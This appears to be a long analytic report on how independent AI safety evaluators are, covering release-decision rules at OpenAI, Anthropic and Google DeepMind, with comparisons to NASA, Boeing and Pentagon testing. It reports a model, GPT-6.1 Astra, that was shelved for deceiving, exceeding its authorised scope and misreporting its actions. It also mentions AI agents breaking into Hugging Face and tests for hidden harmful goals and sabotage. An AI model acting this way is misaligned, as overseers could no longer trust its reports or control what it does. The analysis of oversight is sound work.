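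These studies also measure what happened to banks, not what their risk officers said, so they can't show whether risk officers with a reporting line to the board were franker or whether managers listened to them more.

### Applying the results to AI

None of these studies involved people who evaluate AI. The internal and outside reviews of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report differed in too many ways to show what effect reporting lines had.

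The lesson about back-checks probably applies best to AI evaluations that a second person can repeat. In one respect, repeating a measurement is easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a company can keep a copy of the model it tested and let someone else run the same test again. Rechecking is much harder when the conclusion depends on judgement. For example, a second reading could not settle whether Claude Opus 4 was able to hide a harmful goal. Such cases look more like the ambiguous accounts in Moore and colleagues' experiment, and unnoticed bias is probably the greater danger in them. AI evaluators may be more exposed to this bias than accountants, because they have fewer agreed rules and often write their own criteria.

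Most AI evaluators also have no professional licence, unlike Gujarat's auditors. But those auditors were already certified under the old system, and certification did not keep them honest. A licence may matter more once somebody is checking the work, because an auditor who could lose it has a reason to fear the check. A company can create a similar penalty for unlicensed technical staff, for example by tying pay to accuracy or by not using an unreliable evaluator again.

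Random assignment would be difficult to copy because very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had several dozen audit firms and Italy has more than 150,000 registered accountants. An evaluator drawn by lot might also know little about the developer's systems. According to the abstract of a later version of Vannutelli's paper, the benefits of the Italian reform increase with the auditor's expertise, which suggests that an evaluator's lack of knowledge could offset some of the gain from impartiality. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it surely would with an AI developer.

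The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders. About one in ten plants had lost its power or water supply as a penalty at least once in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that faces no such penalty might receive a more honest report and carry on as before.

It is hardest to predict whether AI evaluators would share the internal auditors' fear of the audit committee. Engineers with plenty of other job offers may worry less about upsetting a manager, but a technical team that has never met the directors may find them more intimidating than auditors do.

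A fairly simple experiment could help test whether evaluators grade differently depending on who receives their report. The organisers would tell half the evaluators that their report would go to the product manager and the other half that it would go to the board. All of them would then grade the same AI conversations. The organisers would need about 115 evaluators in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Moore and colleagues found. The broadband company has far fewer, so a professional association or a government institute would probably have to run the experiment.

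## Who can stop a release at an AI company

An honest report can change nothing even if it reaches the right people, because someone else decides whether to release the product. At the broadband company, the chief operating officer can release a new version of the assistant regardless of the test results. The leading AI developers have published fairly detailed rules about who makes this decision, and events in 2026 give some idea of how those rules work under pressure.

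### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A manager who may overrule a subordinate has formal authority. But if she knows too little to judge his proposal, and his interests are reasonably close to hers, she does best to approve it, which gives him real authority.

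Suppose the chief operating officer has time to study 20 per cent of releases closely enough to form her own view, while an evaluator understands 80 per cent. If these chances are independent, the evaluator's view prevails 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), when he understands the release and she does not. The same calculation applies to anyone else who informs her, so if the product team's manager writes the only summary she reads, he has the real authority.

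In the remaining 16 per cent of cases, neither of them knows enough, and Aghion and Tirole assume that nothing goes ahead. A company with a launch date may well release anyway, so it matters a great deal whether its rules require people to release or to wait when they are unsure.

In the model, close control also gives a subordinate less reason to study the question, because he expects his manager to overrule him. An evaluator whose last three warnings led to no action may test less thoroughly next time.

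An evaluator can also have formal authority without much real authority. Suppose the broadband company gives the head of its evaluation unit a veto, but the chief executive sets her budget and can replace her. She may save the veto for a disaster and approve releases she thinks are merely bad. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a veto might also go unused when the product team fixes faults early to avoid it.

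### A bad result at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger. When tests suggest a model has reached a threshold, the result goes through five steps.

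1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, receives the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It may ask for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts. A high score does not settle the matter.
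3. For a model at the High threshold, staff write a second report on safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse it.

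The Safety Advisory Group's influence therefore comes mainly from its knowledge. The chief executive may often follow its advice, since he has little time to read evidence about virology. But he or his designate also appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. A member who wants another term has the same reason to be lenient as the Italian town auditors had. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

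The board has stronger rights. In a February statement about its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The directors also have a legal reason to use their powers. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation. One requires the new company's directors to consider only its mission when they make decisions about safety and security, so they can't lawfully approve a dangerous launch to please investors.

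However, the framework does not require the committee to approve a release, so directors can intervene only if they learn of a problem in time. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it does not promise to reveal when leadership has overruled the Safety Advisory Group. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information, so leadership would at least find it hard to hide an overruling from staff.

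### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide jointly whether to release a model, after the Alignment Stress-Testing team and others had reviewed the reports on it. If they chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision and the reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing the model.

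Requiring two people to agree gives the Responsible Scaling Officer something close to a veto. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who has a large stake in the company's research. He presumably understands the evidence better than almost anyone, but he is not organisationally independent of the people who build the models.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published risk reports and safety goals. An April amendment added the Trust's powers over external review.

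Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, gives the release decision to committees. The company tests models for signs that they are approaching "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after a governance body finds the argument adequate. The February 2025 version named several possible bodies, all within the company, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

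| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind (2025 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Internal staff, sometimes with outsiders | Internal staff, sometimes with outsiders | Internal staff, sometimes with outsiders |
| Changes the thresholds | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | The company, with no named approver |
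| Advises on release | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers | Staff who write the safety case |
| Decides | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Can reverse the decision | Board | Board, which learns of it beforehand | No named body |
| May a competitor's release lower the standard? | Yes, on three conditions | Yes, if Anthropic admits the overall risk and presses for regulation | Possibly, since adoption may depend on what others do |

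At all three companies, the people who run the tests do not make the final decision. That is defensible, because a release involves more than test results, but it means an evaluator can be overruled even if everyone follows the procedure.

### Who decides what counts as a bad result

An executive who wants to release a model can usually avoid openly overruling an evaluator by arguing that the model has not really crossed the threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and reasonable people could disagree about what is sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic writing as ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but thought it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

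Tests leave more room for this kind of argument as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research. In the running log of its policy, Anthropic (2023) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not have to rely on those judgements alone. That was sensible, though Anthropic both wrote the report and decided that the risk was acceptable.

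A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Many of the changes were improvements or clarifications, but some loosened its requirements. In 2024 it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work.

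Another change was more awkwardly timed. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the security standard required for some of its models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been right that no company could reliably stop such insiders. But an internal auditor would want to know who asked for the change and whether Opus 4 would have met the standard without it.

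Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy this law. It defines severe harm much more broadly than the company's older *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, rather than thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

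Several OpenAI executives, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose changes to the newer document. The legal department manages the process, and the Safety and Security Committee sees any material change. OpenAI must then publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. These rules discourage a company from quietly changing a threshold to suit a launch. However, a state could more easily punish a developer for skipping its own procedure than for following it and reaching a bad judgement.

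### When a competitor goes first

A competitor's release can also let a model pass that would otherwise have failed. If OpenAI finds that another company has released a model with a High or Critical ability and weaker safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that ability. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

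There is a reasonable argument for this. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one chatbot, a second company prevents little harm by withholding a similar one. A competitor with few scruples might also win the market if careful companies stayed out.

The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay ahead of the competitor's gives less protection than it seems to. For example, if OpenAI normally requires safeguards that rate 8 on a ten-point scale and a competitor releases a model at 2, OpenAI could accept a 3 and still be the more careful of the two. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI would assess that risk itself. Two models may also be more dangerous than one, because a criminal banned by one company can turn to the other.

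The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are adequate, so a competitor's release could influence its recommendation even without a formal change to the standard.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. This is more candid than making a promise the company might not keep, but an evaluator can't insist on a measure Anthropic has only recommended.

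### The August slowdown at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model, because of its strong results in preliminary tests. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand testing and slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

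The framework's wording is stricter than that. For a Critical cyber ability, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra remained paused, but some training and evaluation continued under the strictest security controls.

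OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that it had established only that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, or by arguing that the new controls were the ones the rule called for. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as if they had crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out. OpenAI had also expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model became so capable, and in mid-August it was still planning the update. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company broke its rule, because the people bound by the rule also interpret it.

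Still, OpenAI said the pause was very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored. The company would probably not have accepted this if it didn't take its framework seriously.

One part of OpenAI's monitoring system gives staff an unusually direct power to stop an activity. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI has settled what happens when nobody knows enough to decide, and nobody needs to persuade the chief executive first. Such a rule is much easier to have for a training run, which can resume the next morning, than for a product launch that the company has already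 announced.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

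These faults are not among the three dangerous abilities in the *Preparedness Framework*, but the results could still have mattered under the formal procedure. A model that reaches a High threshold may need safeguards against misalignment, and one way to justify releasing it is to show that it rarely deceives people. OpenAI could also have decided that the model was not good enough to sell. Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not establish whether she made it, advised the chief executive to make it, or announced a choice he had already made.

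OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model is evidence that evaluators can prevail. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. The model was close to launch, and OpenAI had described it as state-of-the-art in areas such as software engineering and science.

The circumstances made stopping easier, though. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so there was a commercial reason to stop as well as a safety one. OpenAI could keep selling the earlier version. The public was also watching closely after the summer's incidents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A model that customers loved but that endangered other people would be a more revealing case.

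We can also learn very little from one stopped release about how often evaluators win these arguments. Imagine two companies that should each stop ten releases over several years. Evaluators have a 90 per cent chance of winning each argument at the first company, and a 30 per cent chance at the second. The first company will almost certainly stop at least one release. The second has a 97 per cent chance of doing so (1 − 0.7^10), even though on average it lets through seven releases that it should have stopped. To tell the companies apart, an outsider would need to know how often evaluators had advised against a release and what happened each time.

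OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The evaluators had therefore delayed the product line by weeks rather than ending it, which is probably what they wanted if the later model no longer had the same faults. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Stopping earlier

A release decision comes too late to prevent harm that a model might do during training or while in use inside the company. OpenAI published guidelines on this problem the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's aspiration is for these to be full safety cases, like those in aviation. Requiring the documents would give evaluators an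 earlier chance to object, before the company had spent most of the money and promised customers a product.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller research projects continued.

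Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He chose to wait, and there is no sign that an evaluator forced him to, so the decision is weak evidence about evaluators' power. It does show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay without a public failure to explain it. But a chief executive who can start a delay can usually end it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The policy gives this freedom to the company, so a tester who wants a pause still has to persuade someone.

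### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, quit after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, published five days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as one about culture rather than a missing rule.

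Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But he thought a company rushing from launch to launch could not take enough care, and that its failures would do more harm as models became more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

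OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a spokesperson said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

The events of that summer support both of them to some extent. OpenAI did pause training and hold back a model, but much of the August security work followed the Hugging Face break-in, which is the pattern of failure and repair that Robinson described. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the company, because OpenAI found the problem in testing before customers did.

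Robinson's argument is also consistent with Aghion and Tirole's. The Safety Advisory Group may have the right to ask for more tests, but if the report arrives on Tuesday for a Thursday launch, the group will probably learn too little to object, even if nobody breaks a rule. A company could protect the group by setting a minimum number of days for its review, a rule that would address part of the complaint about culture.

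Robinson is only one witness, and he now has a public position to defend. Readers quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, suggested that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This disclosure would be useful, but it would not necessarily count against Robinson, because someone who still owns shares loses money if his criticism lowers their value.

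### Changes to OpenAI's safety teams

Rules that give evaluators a role are less useful if the company keeps moving the evaluators. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, less than a year after creating it. Carrier Management (2024) reports that some members moved to other groups. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both left the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Robinson made a very similar complaint two years later. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, became an advocate of outside auditing.

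OpenAI lost specialist staff in 2024, but it also strengthened oversight of those who remained. It set up the Safety and Security Committee in May, at first with executives among its members, including the chief scientist and the head of security. In September it made the committee more independent by limiting membership to directors who did not work for the company.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as disbanding a team, since a company can keep a team's name while moving many of its members.

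Safety staff who are moved into product or research groups may learn more there, which is part of the case for the building team, but they would also have new managers and new reasons to want a launch. The *Preparedness Framework* would not prevent such a move. It makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for providing resources but does not guarantee evaluators a separate team, a minimum budget or a particular reporting line.

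### Staff who raise concerns

An evaluator whose managers overrule her may still be able to raise her concerns elsewhere in the company. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the *Preparedness Framework* under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct any breach it confirms. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and published the updated policy in March. The policy forbids retaliation and now lets staff inquire informally about a possible violation, which should help those who are unsure whether what they have seen is serious enough for a formal complaint.

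Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. This gave the people best placed to describe an ignored warning a strong financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

Confidentiality rules can have a similar effect even when a company has good reasons for them. In early October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three safety researchers, and said an investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information and broke company policy. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. Without knowing that, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting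 its secrets or punishing people for raising concerns. Other employees can't be sure either, and may decide it is safer to say nothing.

California's law protects some staff who report dangers. A large developer may not retaliate when an employee who assesses or manages the most serious risks reports a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter. The law's protection covers many evaluators but probably not an ordinary engineer who notices a danger. A quarterly summary could also reach the directors long after the launch.

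That delay matters because nothing in OpenAI's framework suspends a release while someone investigates a concern. If any employee could stop a launch by filing a complaint, one mistaken or resentful person could hold up the company for months, which is presumably why OpenAI ruled out filibusters. A more limited right to delay a release would avoid most of this risk. The broadband company could let any two evaluators delay a release by three working days, during which the risk committee would have to answer their objection in writing and send both documents to the board.

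## Whether independence lasts: spaceflight, aircraft and weapons testing

A company that gives its evaluators the right to delay a release can later take that right away, or leave it in place and stop paying for the people who would use it. Most evaluation units at AI companies are only a few years old, so it is too early to judge whether their independence will last. NASA, Boeing and the Pentagon have relied for much longer on evaluators who were supposed to be independent of the people building spacecraft, airliners or weapons, and all three have been under pressure to save time and money.

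### NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

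NASA set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in 1967. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July but did not give its head direct authority. Safety staff at the field centres, where most of the work took place, still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked.

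The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected to this in 1990 and recommended central funding, but NASA did not adopt the recommendation. A 1999 review found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, which would have let it stop any flight.

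By 2003 the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and exceptions to those requirements. It "bought" safety services from the field centres, so its budget helped determine how much checking it got. One manager in Houston held four roles across the programme, the field centre and headquarters, and NASA expected him to independently assess his own activities.

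The safety staff had some formal authority. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness, and NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But safety staff were largely silent in the meetings about the foam. They couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so they had to accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who knew more than they did. This left the programme with what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

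The engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The Board thought managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

Years of budget decisions had left NASA's safety staff unable to mount a serious challenge, so nobody had to silence them. The journalist Graham Warwick notes that the shuttle's budget and workforce fell by 40 per cent in the 1990s. A 1996 contract transferred much of the safety work to a private company, and NASA dropped tens of thousands of compulsory government inspections. An advisory panel reviewed the change that November and found no unacceptable new risk.

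For several years, the panel seemed to be right. The shuttle completed 87 missions between the two disasters, but even if every flight had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a safe run that long would happen about 42 per cent of the time (0.99^87). A manager can therefore cut safety checks, save money every year and see no harm for a decade, even if the cuts have made each flight more dangerous.

### The independent technical authority

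The Board recommended moving several decisions from the shuttle programme to an independent engineering authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board. The authority would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that the shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body that could grant exceptions to the standards. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

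The Board based this partly on the example of the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had completed more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy separates the people who own technical requirements from the managers who have to meet deadlines. The director of its reactor programme serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many of the people who might put pressure on him.

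The Board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force. The failure rate was 2.9 per cent for the launches it checked and 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. Differences in the rockets and missions may explain some of that gap, and the Board had picked these organisations because they were successful.

The Board's report also contains reasons to be wary of independent checking. The Board warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex, which can cause accidents. It also found that NASA's system-safety engineers were too cut off from mainstream engineering to have much influence on design. The Navy avoided this by making its technical authority responsible for safety, so the people who could refuse an exception were engineers who understood the equipment.

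The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before shuttle flights resumed, and to report its progress to Congress every year. NASA created an Engineering and Safety Center to carry out independent tests and reviews.

NASA's first version of the technical authority lasted about a year before a new administrator changed how it worked. The later arrangement, described in NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, has three authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. They delegate their powers to named individuals at different levels of the agency. NASA regards this as carrying out the Board's recommendation, though the Board wanted a single body to hold the powers that are now spread among many people.

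Seven members of the group that assessed NASA's preparations for flying the shuttle again were not convinced that NASA had changed enough. In *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, these members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues) warned that checking the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment.

The funding arrangement has lasted better than its early history suggested. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that, 15 years after the accident, a senior council decided to keep both the technical authority's structure and its independent funding. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the technical authorities have refused something a programme badly wanted.

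### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Boeing's case is different because its evaluators have a public regulator's authority but work for the company they check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, can authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of its work. Boeing has had this authorisation since 2009. More than 1,000 of its employees, called unit members, inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

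A unit member can withhold an approval that Boeing needs, which is more than most AI evaluators can do. But Boeing pays her, and its managers can affect her promotion and next assignment.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes published figures from a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey cannot show how often pressure changed a decision, but Boeing had evidence of the problem two years before the first crash.

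In 2019 Boeing had all its engineers report to the chief engineer, and its board set up a permanent safety committee. In 2021 it separated the unit's management from the design engineers and business divisions, and a year later it appointed an ombudsperson to whom unit members could take their concerns. A law Congress passed in 2020 also strengthened the FAA's oversight of unit members, according to a speaker at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing.

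The same law required an expert panel to review the results. The panel held more than 250 interviews, examined seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some unit members who raised concerns said their managers had started treating them differently or changed their assignments. Others had not received an expected raise, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

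The panel also found that parts of Boeing's reorganisation had changed little in practice. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. The panel asked for measurements of whether the changes were working, but Boeing did not provide any.

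The FAA did not always support its delegates either. Some FAA staff described cases where their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting them. A company that dislikes an evaluator's answer may not need to pressure her if it can go to her superiors. An outside AI evaluator could face the same problem if a developer's executives are on good terms with the people who run her organisation.

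The panel relied mainly on qualitative evidence, so its report gives a better idea of how pressure works than of how common it is. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of the annual incentive award for Boeing's executives in 2022. The managers above the unit members therefore had much stronger financial reasons to pursue other goals.

There is still a good case for using company employees, who know the aircraft. The FAA would struggle to replace more than 1,000 of them when it was already having trouble keeping experienced staff. The panel found that the unit had enough people, facilities and support to do its work, but worried that experience was declining. None of the panel's 53 recommendations would end the arrangement.

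Protecting evaluators from pressure also made some Boeing employees hesitant to discuss whether a design complied with the rules, and people sometimes saw a heated technical discussion as interference. That makes it harder to settle problems early, which is one of the main advantages of having evaluators inside the company.

Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation. The FAA gave the company 90 days to produce an action plan, half the time the panel had suggested. The agency accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) and promised to track each one.

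### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had stronger legal protection than the evaluators at NASA or Boeing. It oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. These tests matter because a weapon can meet its technical specifications and still be of little use to soldiers, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO.

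Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate approved it by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The army, navy and air force wanted the weapons they were buying, so Congress put the office outside their programmes.

The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, has a legal right to see the Pentagon's test records, and must approve the plans for operational tests of major weapons. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. The secretary may go ahead after a bad report, but Congress will have seen it and can refuse to fund the weapon.

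On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), placed the office's senior civilian leaders on leave immediately and gave officials seven days to end its contractor support. Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that this work was slowing weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

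The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The table combines its figures with staffing numbers from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
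| Programmes for each authorised civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The workload per post nearly tripled, even though the office oversaw a third fewer programmes. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not because of the cuts. The office may have regained some posts. GAO's breakdown by department adds up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, but Hegseth allowed 45 civilian and military staff in total, so the later figure may count both.

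Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in areas they knew little about. A contractor managed the test data, so the end of a support contract disrupted their access for about two months, even though they still had the legal right to see it. They also lost secure workspace for classified programmes. Senior civilians who had dealt with military leaders on more equal terms had left, which probably made the remaining staff easier to ignore.

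The staff thought these changes made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff had an interest in saying so, and it could take years to find out whether they were right.

The services can also avoid some of the office's oversight by using a faster route for developing weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services could use the route to escape testing requirements.

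In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. POGO put archived copies online.

People disagree about the reason for the staff cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that one reason was the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system. Hegseth's memo does not mention Golden Dome. If the sources are right, the office was punished partly for doing its job, which would give its remaining staff a reason to be less demanding.

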